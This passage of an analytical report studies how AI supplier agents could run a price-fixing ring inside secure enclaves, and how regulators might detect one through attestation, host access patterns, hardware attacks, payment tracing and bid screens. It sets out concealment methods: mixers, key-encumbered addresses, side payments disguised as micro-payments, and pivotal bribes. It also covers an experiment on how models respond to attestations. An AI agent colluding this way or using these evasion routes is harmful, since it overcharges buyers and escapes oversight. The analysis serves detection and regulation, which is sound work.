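Attestation is also becoming a routine part of running software. Nvidia's documentation for protected workloads lists ordinary features that depend on it, such as downloading encrypted software images and releasing stored passwords or keys. An honest supplier's agent might therefore produce a quote every time it starts. In finance, *Enabling TEE searching for Protect fast mode* describes how Flashbots shares users' full transactions with searchers that run in enclaves, because the enclave prevents them from using the information to trade ahead of the user. These searchers have good reason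 to keep their code secret from each other. If every unknown measurement triggered an alarm, most alarms would be false.

The measurement is more informative when the overseer can link it to several competing suppliers. Suppliers with an innocent explanation could support it by giving the code to an independent expert bound to confidentiality. The expert could check that the code matched the measurement, so the suppliers couldn't substitute a harmless program. If the program loaded more code after the attestation, the expert would need to see that too. Refusing to cooperate would be more suspicious than the measurement itself, although some honest firms would also refuse.

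### Whether language models trust an attestation

A sealed deal can work only if the agents act on the attestation. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (March 2026), Bottazzi and Park tested how language models respond to such evidence. They used the sealed negotiation that Stephenson and colleagues proposed between an inventor's agent and a buyer's agent. Bottazzi and Park call its setting an NDAI zone.

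Each of ten models played the seller's agent and received a message from a buyer asking for the technical details of an invention. The instructions had four versions. The first stated that the model was not in an enclave, and the other three stated that it was. The third and fourth also required the model to call a verification tool, which reported a valid attestation in the third version and a failed one in the fourth. With ten inventions and five repetitions of each combination, there were 2,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, also one of the ten sellers, scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). None of the agents ran in an enclave, and the tool's results were made up.

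| Average disclosure | Told no enclave | Told enclave | Valid attestation | Failed attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

A failed attestation made every model more cautious than the claim alone did. With a valid attestation, seven models revealed more than they had with the claim alone, and three revealed less. GPT-5.2 was almost as open without proof as with it.

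Bottazzi and Park also calculate an index of how far each model relies on the attestation. If *C* is the change in disclosure that the claim causes and *A* is the further change that a valid attestation causes, the index is

*A* / (|*C*| + |*A*|).

The score runs from −1 to 1. Grok 3 scores 0.97, GPT-5.2 scores 0.09 and GPT-4o scores −0.81. A model can score high even when the attestation had only a small effect. Grok 3's disclosure rose by only 0.11 after a valid attestation, compared with 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Grok 3 scores higher because it ignored the claim almost completely.

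The experiment measures trust only indirectly, since a model might believe the attestation and still decide to reveal little. The instruction to call the tool may also have made some models more wary, whatever result the tool returned. This might help explain why GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed nothing in at least half of their runs with a valid attestation. The experiment tested the sale of an invention, so its results may not apply to price fixing.

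An earlier trial by Bottazzi and Park tested a situation closer to a secret pact. They had language models play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and plan their moves in secret. Bottazzi and Park expected private negotiation in an NDAI zone to produce more alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones and sent fewer messages. The researchers suspect that the models didn't recognise the protection they had, and ran the later experiment for that reason.

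These results should do little to reassure anyone if the suppliers' owners organise the ring, because the owners can write a few lines of ordinary software that compare the measurement and refuse to connect if it is wrong. The language model then never has to judge the evidence. The models' weakness matters more if agents try to form a side deal on their own initiative. An investigator might even be able to trap models that reveal more because of an unproven claim, by telling them that a monitored channel is a secure enclave and waiting to see what they propose. An agent that insisted on a valid attestation would avoid the trap, and newer models may weigh the evidence better than these ten did.

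### Registers of measurements

A public register could help people match a measurement to its program. BuilderNet's list is a simple example, and Flashbots has designed a more complete system called Flashtestations. When a block builder starts in an enclave, it creates a key that never leaves the enclave and obtains a quote. One register records the blockchain addresses of these keys, another lists the programs approved for a given task, and a log records every attestation and every change to those approvals. Software described in Automata's *DCAP* can verify Intel quotes on a blockchain, so readers don't have to trust a register's operator to check them.

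If the entries also link to source code through reproducible or attestable builds, an honest group can use a register to show everyone what its joint program does, but A, B and C would not register their program.

The marketplace could respond by accepting bids only from agents that run registered programs, so that it knows which code produced each bid. But a bidding program needs information from the supplier, such as its costs and the lowest price it will accept. The ring could work out these figures in its own enclave, and the registered program would still bid exactly as its published code requires. Attestation wouldn't reveal this, because it proves only what is running in a particular enclave, not that the supplier has no other.

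Cloud companies are better placed to find the second enclave. They could record the measurement and customer name for every enclave they start, and let a regulator search for private programs that link competitors. A ring could avoid this by using its own server or a company that keeps no such records. It could also start a common image and load its program later, as the trading firm did with its bot.

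A ban on loading code later would block this last method, but it would also block the trading firm. A milder rule would require each image to log a hash of any code it loads. The owner could keep the code secret until a regulator demanded it, and the regulator could then use the hash to check whether it was the right version. A public log would let competitors see when a firm launched or updated its software, which is a reason to give only regulators access.

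## Secret Network and attacks on the hardware: what the host can learn

An enclave's host carries its network traffic and usually stores its data, both encrypted. Some blockchains have let almost anyone act as a host, so researchers could measure how much a host can learn. On Secret Network, the first public blockchain to run smart contracts in enclaves, a host could find out who paid whom without breaking into the enclave. In 2025, researchers showed that a host with physical access to the machine and about $1,000 of equipment can break into the enclave.

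### How encrypted reads reveal a payment

Jean-Louis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SGXonerated*, reviewed the code of Secret Network, Oasis, Phala and Obscuro (now called Ten), four blockchains that run contracts in enclaves. They looked for leaks that could occur even if the chips worked as intended. Only Secret had applications in everyday use at the time, and anyone with a compatible processor could run one of its nodes.

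An enclave has limited space, so a contract on Secret keeps its records in a database on the host's disk. The enclave encrypts both the name and the content of each record. It has to use the same encrypted name each time it requests a record, so the host can recognise the name without being able to read it. The list of records that a program reads and writes, identified by these names, is called its access pattern.

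Secret's private tokens keep each account's balance in a separate record. The sender's address is public, because the sender pays a fee in the network's public currency, but the receiver, the amount and the balances should stay secret. To make a transfer, the contract reads its own status, then the sender's balance, then the receiver's balance. Suppose A pays B, and B later pays someone else. The host's log might look like this, with the encrypted names shortened:

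| Record the contract reads | A's payment | B's later payment |
|---|---|---|
| Contract status | 6592ff | 6592ff |
| Sender's balance | 9e82b0 | 3d4982 |
| Receiver's balance | 3d4982 | a71c05 |

After the first payment, the host knows only that the receiver's record is 3d4982. When B makes a payment, B's address is public and 3d4982 appears in the sender's position, so the host learns that A paid B. Jean-Louis and colleagues only had to add a print statement to the part of the node's software that runs outside the enclave to produce such a log. They confirmed the leak by sending tokens between their own accounts on a test network. An account that never sends anything would be harder to identify, but a host could presumably send a token to a suspected address and see which record the contract reads.

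The bidding program that A, B and C share would leak in a similar way if it kept a separate record for each member. A host could estimate the number of members and compare which records the program reads before each auction with which supplier wins. Secret's nodes also store contract code unencrypted, so a host could read the ring's rules unless the members supplied them later as encrypted data.

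The four platforms differed in how much a host could see:

| Platform | Smallest unit the host could distinguish | Protection against replay when studied |
|---|---|---|
| Secret Network | A single record | None |
| Oasis (Sapphire and Cipher) | A single record | Yes |
| Obscuro, now Ten | A 4-kilobyte block | Planned |
| Phala | A 4-kilobyte page of memory | Yes, except for outside databases |

The host learns less when it can observe memory use only in larger units. If an account takes up 64 bytes, a 4-kilobyte page holds 64 accounts, and the host learns only that the program used one of them. The same 64 accounts share the page every time, though, so other clues can narrow down which one was used. The accounts of a three-agent ring would probably fit on one page, in which case the host would learn little beyond when the ring's program was active.

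### Replaying payments to find the amounts

The access pattern doesn't reveal how much A paid. Jean-Louis and colleagues used another flaw in Secret to find the amount. Its enclaves would run any valid transaction that the host supplied, even if the blockchain had not confirmed it, and would accept old versions of records. A host could therefore rerun someone's encrypted payment on its own machine, restore the records and try again, without affecting the real blockchain.

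The host sets the sender's simulated balance to zero, simulates a transfer of a chosen amount from its own account to the sender, and then reruns the sender's payment. The rerun succeeds only if the transfer was large enough to cover the payment. Suppose A paid B 300 tokens. The rerun succeeds when the host transfers 512 tokens and fails when it transfers 256, so the payment must be between 257 and 512. Eight more attempts, each halving the range, give the exact figure.

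Account balances leak through a different limit. The token contract rejects any payment that would push the receiver's balance above 2^128 − 1. If the largest simulated payment that an account can accept is *P*, its balance is

2^128 − 1 − *P*.

Finding *P* takes about 128 attempts. Jean-Louis and colleagues measured about 0.4 seconds per attempt for a similar attack, which suggests the search would take less than a minute. The host doesn't need real money, because it can inflate its simulated balance by replaying old records.

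By February 2023, Secret's most popular private tokens had 44,900 unique senders and 1.08 million successful transactions. The flaws put all of these at risk, but the researchers ran their attacks on local and test networks and did not collect real users' data.

They also found that Secret's developers had an accidental backdoor. Any software the developers signed could read the keys stored in the enclaves, so the developers could have signed a version that printed the network's master key. The developers could not prove that they had never done this. Oasis and Phala avoided the problem by making enclaves check that the network had approved an update on the blockchain.

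### What Secret fixed

After the disclosure, Secret's developers made the enclaves check that a transaction was on the blockchain before running it. This blocked the replays described above, but the enclaves didn't check that the records on the host's disk were current, so a host could still replace some or all of them with older versions. Hosts that had joined before the fix could also keep carrying out the original attacks.

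The developers let users add decoys to hide who receives a payment. The contract reads the decoys' records along with the real receiver's, so the host can't tell which record is the receiver's. But an attacker can add many of its own addresses to the pool of possible decoys and then rule them out. Secret's most popular token had about 36,000 addresses, and Jean-Louis and colleagues estimated that adding another 10,000 would cost $52.71 and expose about a fifth of the decoys in each payment. Using more decoys protects the receiver better but raises the fee.

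Oblivious RAM, a more thorough solution, rearranges stored data and makes extra reads so that the host can't tell which record the program was using. The number of reads grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so a million records need roughly twice as many reads per access as a thousand. Secret's developers saw "no clear path forward" for adding it at the time. The ring can hide its access pattern much more simply, by having its program read and rewrite all three members' records every time. Access patterns are therefore more useful against a large scheme, such as a Dark DAO with thousands of members, than against a small ring.

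Hosts could also give users false answers. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 enclave blockchains and found five vulnerable to attacks that give an enclave old data or run several copies of it. On Secret, a user who wanted to read a contract's data sent its address unencrypted. An attacker between the user and the network could replace the address with that of another copy of the contract, and the user couldn't tell which copy had answered. In a test, a counter that stood at 2 appeared to the user as 1. The attack worked despite the protection against replay that Jean-Louis and colleagues had proposed. Wilde and colleagues suggested including the address in the encrypted part of the request.

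An overseer in that position might be able to disrupt a ring without reading its deal. If C's agent received a wrong answer about whose turn it was to win, it would bid low in the wrong round, and the program might then take its deposit.

### The 2025 attacks on memory

In autumn 2025 two groups of researchers published three attacks on the hardware: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three use a small device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. Server processors encrypt the data they send to memory, but identical data in the same location always produces the same encrypted result. Someone who records this traffic can gradually work out the data from the repetitions. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, compared with a terabyte on servers.

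| Attack | Enclaves affected | Cost of equipment | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | Reveals secrets, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Mostly tampers with protected data |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Reveals secrets, including attestation keys |

The costs of the first two attacks come from The Hacker News (2025), and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) gives the third. Earlier work put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and, for TEE.fail, control of the core of its operating system, as Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. A host has both. According to SecurityWeek, the WireTap team extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

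With such a key, an attacker can sign a quote for any program, including one that runs outside an enclave. TEE.fail forged Intel attestations that passed as coming from a fully updated machine. Chuang and colleagues also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then extracted a Secret node's private key and used it to obtain the master key that protects every contract on the network.

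They also showed that a malicious operator of BuilderNet, a network of Ethereum block builders, could trade ahead of its users undetected. Flashbots replied that the attack was on a laboratory copy that did not reflect the live system's security model.

The chip makers do not plan to fix the problem in current products. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its enclaves' protection. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and rules out mitigations. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update.

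### How the networks responded

After WireTap, Secret Network stopped accepting new nodes, limited the network to a list of trusted ones and replaced its master key. It planned to admit new nodes by community vote, or automatically if they ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. These changes control who can be a host, but a host can still see as much in the access pattern as before.

Phala (2025) announced that it would move from SGX to Intel's TDX and Nvidia's protected processors. Four weeks later, TEE.fail broke TDX as well. Oasis said that WireTap and Battering RAM had not affected it, and credited the layers of protection in its design.

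Secret, Phala, Oasis and others then formed a group called Proof of Cloud, whose members check each other's servers and certify that they are in data centres that prevent physical tampering. By 2026, Chuang and colleagues found that enclave networks were moving towards such checks or towards lists of approved processors.

Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX*, reports that Intel will drop SGX from server processors after the Diamond Rapids generation and concentrate on TDX, while continuing security updates until the early 2030s. Antipov describes the difficulty of adapting software as SGX's main problem. Moving to TDX won't by itself stop attacks on memory, since TEE.fail works on both.

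Secret is still in business and now sells its technology for use with AI agents. Secret Network Foundation's *AITECH Cloud Network and Secret Network Partner to Bring Confidential AI* (2026) announces a plan to add confidential computing to Agent Forge, a platform for AI agents.

### A host that works with the overseer

If A, B and C rent a server for their enclave, a regulator could ask the company that owns it to install the equipment and extract the program's keys. The regulator might then be able to read the ring's rules, deposits and bids, which would be far stronger evidence than an unknown measurement or a suspicious pattern of wins. The ring could try to prevent this by running the enclave on its own server, because a host who is one of the colluders has no reason to help.

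A deal on a shared blockchain is more exposed because many hosts run the same contract, and the overseer needs the cooperation of only one. Until Secret restricted access in 2025, the overseer could have set up its own node instead. The restrictions protect honest users from a malicious host, but they also keep out an investigator who lacks permission to join.

A blockchain also keeps old encrypted transactions, which someone might decrypt years later. In 2022, researchers found an earlier flaw in Intel's chips that could have revealed Secret's master key. According to SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, anyone with the key could have read every private transaction since that version of the chain began, and nobody could be sure whether an attacker had already used the flaw. Replacing the key protects later transactions, but anyone who copied the old key can still read the earlier ones. A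 cartel that stored its deal on such a network would therefore risk exposure from future attacks as well as present ones.

### Doubt among the colluders

Forged attestations also undermine the trust between members. If B's owner supplies the server, B could extract the server's attestation key, run an altered program outside any enclave and send A and C a quote that passes every normal check. B could then read their costs, cheat on the rotation or take their deposits. The overseer could do the same by posing as a hosting company and offering the ring a fake enclave.

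Even a small doubt could be enough to deter a member. Suppose each of the three expects to earn a third of the ring's $200,000, or about $66,700. If the enclave is fake, the member loses its $30,000 deposit and may also face a fine. If *G* is the expected gain and *L* the total loss from a fake enclave, joining is worthwhile only if the chance of a fake is below

*G* / (*G* + *L*).

With no fine, the member could accept up to a 69% chance that the enclave is fake. If a fake enclave also led to a $1 million fine, the limit would fall to about 6%. The risk of a forgery by another member therefore deters less than the risk of a trap set by a regulator. Members who already trust each other may not care about either risk, but they have less need for an enclave.

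The ring could insist on a certificate showing that the server is in a large company's data centre. This would make a forgery by B much harder, since B couldn't easily get to the machine to tamper with it. But the host would then be a company that keeps customer records and has to obey court orders, so a regulator could reach the server.

### When breaking an enclave pays

A hosting company might also break into an enclave for its own profit. Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou (2025), in *TEEBFT*, assume that physical access is always enough to extract an enclave's secrets, and calculate when extracting them would be worth the risk. They take the threshold from Stephenson and colleagues' model of an invention sale and divide it by *β*, the fraction of the total value that the conspirators can capture before someone stops them.

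For a system with five large cloud companies, where three would have to conspire, they set *β* at 6% and each company's loss if caught at $135 billion, or 7.5% of a $1.8 trillion market value. They put the conspirators' chance of getting caught at 15%, based on an estimate that a price-fixing cartel has a 13% to 17% chance of being caught each year. The result is about $1.19 trillion. It falls to about $355 billion if the chance of getting caught is 5%. The real chance is hard to know because nobody can count the conspiracies that escaped detection.

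The ring's position looks much weaker if it uses one small hosting company that could copy all its records at once. With a $1 million penalty, a 20% chance of detection was enough to protect the ring's $200,000, but at 15% the same penalty protects only about $176,000. A larger company would be safer in this respect because it has more to lose.

If a regulator orders the break-in instead, the harm falls mainly on honest users. On a network like Secret, the key that decrypts the ring's contract data also decrypts everyone else's. Breaking into a server that runs only the ring's program would expose fewer people's data, but if the regulator extracts the server's attestation key, anyone who steals that key could impersonate a genuine enclave until Intel revokes it. The suppliers could also argue in court that someone able to forge an attestation might have forged the records of the deal. A regulator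 would therefore want evidence from outside the enclave, such as bank records, to support whatever it found inside.

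## Payments and escrow: following money around a sealed deal

An investigator who can't open the enclave can still look for payments. Suppliers A, B and C each put down a $30,000 deposit, and those deposits leave records outside the enclave. The records are useful only if the investigator can connect them to the three suppliers. Some deals also need hardly any money.

### The deposits, step by step

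Suppose the members pay in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar, on a public blockchain. Each supplier buys 30,000 USDC from an exchange, a company that swaps dollars for tokens, and sends them to the escrow address that the ring's program controls.

| Step | Public blockchain | Exchange | Enclave only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Three payments of $30,000 to one address | Each customer's name and the address it paid | The purpose of the deposits and the rules |
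| Holding period | A balance of $90,000 that doesn't move | Nothing new | Each member's share and whose turn it is to win |
| Forfeit | Nothing until the program pays out | Nothing new | Who broke the rules |
| Payout | Payments from the escrow address | Names of members who swap tokens back into dollars | The reason for each amount |

The amounts can reveal a forfeit. If C loses its deposit to A and B, three payments of $30,000 go in and two of $45,000 come out. The program could disguise this by paying uneven sums to new addresses over several weeks. A private token would also hide the amounts, unless it leaked them to hosts as Secret Network's tokens once did.

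The exchange's records matter most because they contain names. A regulator who obtained them would see three competitors sending the same sum to the same address. The members might say this was an honest joint purchase, but they would probably prefer to avoid having to explain it by passing the money through other addresses first.

### Linking addresses

Investigators use three main clues to connect such addresses: amount, timing and common funding. If $30,000 enters a chain of addresses and $30,000 leaves it an hour later, the amount and the timing both suggest a single payment. A new address usually needs a little currency to pay network fees, so if three new addresses received their first coins from the same source, one party may control them all.

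Mixers are services designed to remove these clues. Users of Tornado Cash, one of the best known, deposit a fixed amount, such as 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency) or 1,000 USDC, together with a code derived from a secret. To withdraw to a new address, they prove they know the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. Everyone in a pool deposits the same amount, so the amount can't link a withdrawal to a particular deposit. A third party can submit the withdrawal and take its fee from the money, so the new address doesn't need to be funded beforehand.

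Many users carelessly undo this protection. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash*, studied about 416,000 withdrawals on three blockchains up to August 2024. Their first rule finds people who withdrew to the address they had deposited from. The second finds direct payments between a depositing address and a withdrawing one. Together these rules linked between 5.1% and 12.6% of withdrawals to deposits.

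A third rule matches each remaining deposit with the next withdrawal, on the assumption that people want their money back quickly. It added 15 to 22 percentage points and brought the total to as much as 34.7%. On Ethereum the linked withdrawals were worth about $2.3 billion. The next withdrawal may belong to a stranger, and Cristodaro and colleagues trust this rule less than the other two, though they report that chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The rule also worked less well on large sums, matching 11,474 of 28,217 withdrawals from the 0.1 ETH pool but only 3,170 of 34,865 from the 100 ETH pool.

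An earlier study, *Blockchain is Watching You* (2020), ranked possible deposit addresses by how closely their activity resembled that of the withdrawing address. When the deposit was recent, the correct address was on average among the closest 20 candidates in one test and the closest five in another. But the researchers used other linking rules to identify the correct addresses, so they tested the method on people who had already made a mistake those rules could detect.

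Splitting a payment across pools of different fixed amounts can create a new clue. *Tutela* (2022), a tool for checking privacy on Ethereum, looks for an address whose withdrawals from several pools exactly match another address's deposits. A supplier who moved $30,500 as thirty payments of 1,000 USDC and five of 100 would leave a distinctive combination. The rule ignores addresses that use only one pool, so it would miss a $30,000 transfer made as thirty payments of 1,000 USDC. Railgun, a newer service, accepts any amount. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (2026) identifies this as a source of leaks that fixed amounts avoid.

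To expose the ring, an investigator has to link at least two of its three members. If the members were as careless as the average Tornado Cash user, and the investigator had an independent 34.7% chance of linking each one, the chance of linking two or more would be about 28%. If the investigator used only the two more reliable rules, the chance of linking each member would fall to 12.6%, and the chance of linking two or more to about 4%. Software that never reuses an address and waits a random time before withdrawing should be harder to link than the average user.

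### How AI agents pay each other

Many AI agents now make payments themselves, most visibly through x402, a protocol that the exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. An agent asks a website for something, such as data or computing time, and the site replies with a price. The agent then signs a payment order, usually in USDC. A company called a facilitator submits the order to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

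Most of these payments are too small for cards. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.64 million payments on the blockchain Base in the 30 days to early August 2026. They totaled $639,049, an average of about 5.5 cents each, while the payment company Stripe charges 30 cents plus 2.9% for a standard online card payment in the US. In *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, Grigera Naón (2026) reports figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis that put the running total on Base above 138 million payments by the third quarter of 2026. The typical new wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after receiving money, compared with 73 days in late 2025.

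Each payment leaves a public record of the two addresses, the amount, the time and the facilitator. The record doesn't show what the agent bought or who controls the addresses. Researchers also can't be sure that every payment they count used x402. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) identified payments mainly by facilitators' addresses and warns that its count may include tests, maintenance and unrelated transfers.

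Much of this traffic is not ordinary trade. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. They grouped addresses mainly by common funding and then checked whether money left each group. They classed 21.2% of payments as fictitious, because an address paid itself or the money never left a closed group. Another 63.8% were between linked addresses, and only 15% reached anyone outside.

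The largest recipient, a service called lnpay, shows how the method works. One funder gave 337 wallets identical sums of $40 or $50. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's main address, which sent 98% of the money it received back to the funder. Across the whole market, it takes 112 individual wallets to account for half of all payments, but only three operators once addresses are grouped in this way.

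Common funding does not prove common control, however, because companies that manage wallets for many customers' agents often fill them all from one account. If A, B and C used the same wallet company, an investigator might link them even if they were honest, and if they were colluding, they could point to the company as an innocent explanation. Ling and colleagues therefore rely mainly on whether money returns to its source. That test is less useful for escrow, because an honest deposit also returns to its owner when the contract ends.

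Escrow between agents is becoming common. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, an online tracker, counts 17,831 escrows between agents on the Cardano blockchain since June 2025. It identifies the agent behind only 584 of the 39,843 addresses it has recorded making agent payments.

A ring could hide side payments in this traffic. Suppose C owes A $15,000 and pays by pretending to buy data at 5.5 cents a time. This would take about 273,000 payments, less than a hundredth of the number lnpay's wallets made. Based on Ling and colleagues' estimate of the network fees for all x402 payments on Base, the fees would come to about $700, which the facilitator would pay. C could also buy one overpriced report for $15,000. That payment would stand out among x402 payments but not among ordinary business invoices.

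### When one address has several owners

All of these methods assume that each address belongs to one party. *Liquefaction* calls this the single-entity address-ownership assumption. It normally holds because anyone who knows an address's key can take everything in it, so people don't share keys. Key encumbrance removes this risk, because only the enclave program holds the key.

Control of the money can then change without a transfer on the blockchain. An address might hold 15 ETH, of which Alice may spend 5 and Bob 10. If Bob sells his share to Carol, the program updates its private records, but the blockchain still shows an address with 15 ETH. The program can also pay someone by handing over the key to an address that already holds money.

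The ring could use this to avoid a shared escrow account. Each member would move $30,000 to a new address whose key the enclave holds, which would look like a company moving money between its own wallets. No payment on the blockchain would connect the three. If C cheated, the program would give A and B control of C's address, and nothing would appear on the blockchain until they spent the money.

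An address's history also becomes less reliable as evidence of who is using it. Austgen and colleagues give the example of Alice, who belongs to a group whose members have proved that they are not under sanctions. She rents her address to Mallory, who is under sanctions. When Mallory's money arrives, the program lets Mallory send 99% of it onwards and leaves Alice 1% as her fee. An exchange that checks the address sees only Alice's clean record.

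Deposits, balances and spending remain public despite encumbrance. A member who wants dollars also has to sell the tokens to someone, usually a company that asks for a name. But the date and amount of that sale may reveal little about when the member earned the money or from whom.

### Deals that need little money

When ring members take turns winning, the buyer pays each of them through the contracts. Side payments are useful only if some turns are worth more than others. Suppose the ring's $200,000 overcharge gives A $80,000, B $70,000 and C $50,000. To share it equally, A would have to pay C about $13,300 and B would have to pay C about $3,300. Alternatively, the program could record these sums as credits and give C a more valuable contract next time.

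The agents can also avoid a transfer by using payment in kind. A's agent could give C's agent free computing time, or free access to data it normally sells. A public blockchain records only completed payments, so the free service would not appear there. A's server logs might show it, but an investigator would have to know where to look and what the service was worth.

A group can also earn its reward from the market. Austgen and colleagues describe a Dark DAO that bets that a token's price will fall, votes for a decision that lowers it and shares the profit. If the group bets against 100,000 tokens at $10 and the price drops to $9, it earns $100,000 before costs, at the expense of other traders. Sharing the profit would leave payouts to trace, but the members could place separate bets instead. The company that takes the bets would then have the best evidence, because it could see who bet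 just before the vote.

### The pivotal bribe

A vote buyer normally has to pay voters enough to make up for a result they dislike. Austgen and colleagues describe an offer that can cost the briber almost nothing. The briber promises every voter a tiny sum for voting "no", and a large sum if that vote turns out to be pivotal, meaning that changing it would change the result.

Suppose 101 people vote, and each gains $50 if "yes" wins and loses $50 if "no" wins. The briber offers 10 cents for a "no" vote, or $100.10 if the vote is pivotal. A voter whose vote isn't pivotal can't affect the result, so voting "no" earns an extra 10 cents. A pivotal voter who chooses "no" is $100 worse off because of the result but receives $100.10, so they also end up 10 cents better off than if they had voted "yes".

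If everyone accepts, "no" wins by 101 to 0 and no single vote could change the result. Paying each of *n* voters a small amount *ε* costs only *n* · *ε* in total.

| "No" votes | Winner | Total bribes |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | No | $10.10 |
| 91 | No | $9.10 |
| 52 | No | $5.20 |
| 51 | No | $5,105.10 |
| 50 | Yes | $5.00 |

The voters together lose $10,100 from the result and receive $10.10. They would all be better off if they agreed to refuse, but each would then be tempted to break the agreement for 10 cents.

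The offer works only if voters believe that the briber can pay in the worst case, when exactly 51 vote "no" and every one of them is pivotal. If *U* is what each voter gains from "yes" and loses from "no", the briber must set aside

(*n* + 1)/2 · (2*U* + *ε*).

The deposit in this example is $5,105.10, the cost of buying 51 votes in the ordinary way. If everyone accepts, the briber gets $5,095 back. The bribes might be too small to notice, but an observer could still see a large deposit and an almost equal refund, unless encumbrance hides them.

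The reasoning also assumes that voters care only about money. Someone with a conscience, or a reputation to protect, might refuse 10 cents, and many people wouldn't bother to claim it. AI agents that vote for their owners might accept automatically. The briber can tolerate some refusals, as the table shows, but a nearly even split is risky. If each voter independently had a 50% chance of accepting, the briber would win only half the time. There would be about an 8% chance of exactly 51 "no" votes, so the expected cost would be about $407.

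Large voters are harder to bribe this way. Someone who holds 51% of the tokens is always pivotal, so the briber has to pay them the large sum every time. The cheap version of the bribe is therefore impractical in DAOs where a few large holders decide most votes.

### What payment monitoring can catch

Payment monitoring is most likely to catch deals that pay many people or regularly compensate members for losing. If a vote buyer pays hundreds of sellers from one account, the shared source of funds can link the payments. A ring that sends deposits straight from named exchange accounts to a single address can also be detected if a regulator can get the exchange's records.

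A, B and C can avoid both mistakes. If they take turns and let the enclave hold their bidding keys, there may be no payment between them to find. If they use deposits, three separate encumbered addresses would look like ordinary company savings. A search of all payments would probably miss them and instead flag many honest users of escrow and of shared wallet companies.

Payment records are more useful once a regulator has other reasons to suspect particular suppliers. If it suspects A, B and C, it can obtain their bank and exchange records, follow each $30,000 to its new address and ask who controls the key. It would be suspicious if three competitors had set aside the same sum in the same week and couldn't show that they were free to spend it.

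## Procurement cartels: finding collusion from bids alone

Bids alone can give an investigator reason to suspect particular suppliers. Human bidding rings also hide their terms, and economists have built statistical tests, called screens, that look for a ring's effects in its bids. Public procurement averages about 12% of national GDP (Chassang and Kawai, 2025, *Collusion in Public Procurement*), and many public buyers publish every bid, so economists have plenty of data.

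A typical ring chooses a winner before the auction. The other members submit cover bids, which are meant to lose while making the auction look competitive.

### Who stays lowest when an auction is rerun

Japan's national government used to set a secret maximum price for construction work, and if every bid exceeded it, the firms bid again. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022), in *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, used these second rounds to look for winners chosen in advance by a cartel. If two honest firms nearly tie for the lowest bid in the first round, either could be lower in the second, so their order should reverse about half the time. In a cartel, the chosen winner stays lowest however close the first-round bids were.

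The data covered about 42,000 auctions worth some $40 billion. The lowest bidder in the first round was also lowest in the second more than 95% of the time, even when the first round was nearly tied. If the second round after a near tie were a coin toss, the chance of the first-round low bidder staying lowest in at least 19 of 20 auctions would be about 1 in 50,000.

The second- and third-lowest bidders swapped places about half the time, which suggests that the leader did not stay lowest simply because it had lower costs. Lasting cost differences should have kept the other two in order as well. Kawai and Nakabayashi identified more than 1,000 firms whose bids were inconsistent with competition. These firms had won about 15,000 projects, or 37% of the total. This evidence is statistical and does not mean that the firms were convicted of collusion.

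A marketplace for AI agents could create the same kind of evidence by occasionally rejecting every bid and asking for new ones.

### The gap around the winning bid

In many Japanese auctions, almost no losing bid came close to the winning one. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) argues that competition can't explain extreme cases of this pattern, whatever the firms know about each other.

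Suppose a supplier wins 30 of 100 contracts at $90,000 each. If no rival is within 1% of its winning bids, it could raise every bid by 1%, still win all 30 and collect another $27,000. An honest firm would not keep passing up this money, but a cartel member might, because a wide gap ensures that the wrong member doesn't win by mistake.

To turn this into a test, let *D*(*ρ*) be the share of auctions a firm would still have won after raising its bids by a fraction *ρ*. For an honest firm,

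[log *D*(*ρ*) − log *D*(0)] / log(1 + *ρ*) ≤ −1,

apart from sampling error. In words, a 1% rise should cost the firm at least about 1% of its wins. Otherwise it would earn more revenue for less work.

Chassang and colleagues applied their tests to about 7,000 city auctions and 78,000 national ones. They had no confession or conviction for most of these auctions, but the gap was more common where winning bids were high. In industries that authorities had investigated for bid rigging, it was also more common before the investigation than after.

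### Close bids and the Swiss road builders

The Swiss competition authority began with a different clue, which was that bid rigging in its earlier cases had made the bids in an auction more alike (Switzerland's note for the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations*, 2022). It measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. A second measure compares the lowest bid with the next lowest. According to Swiss Economics' *Detecting Bid Rigging*, a ring typically leaves a safety margin between these two, so the losing bids are close to each other but not to the winner's.

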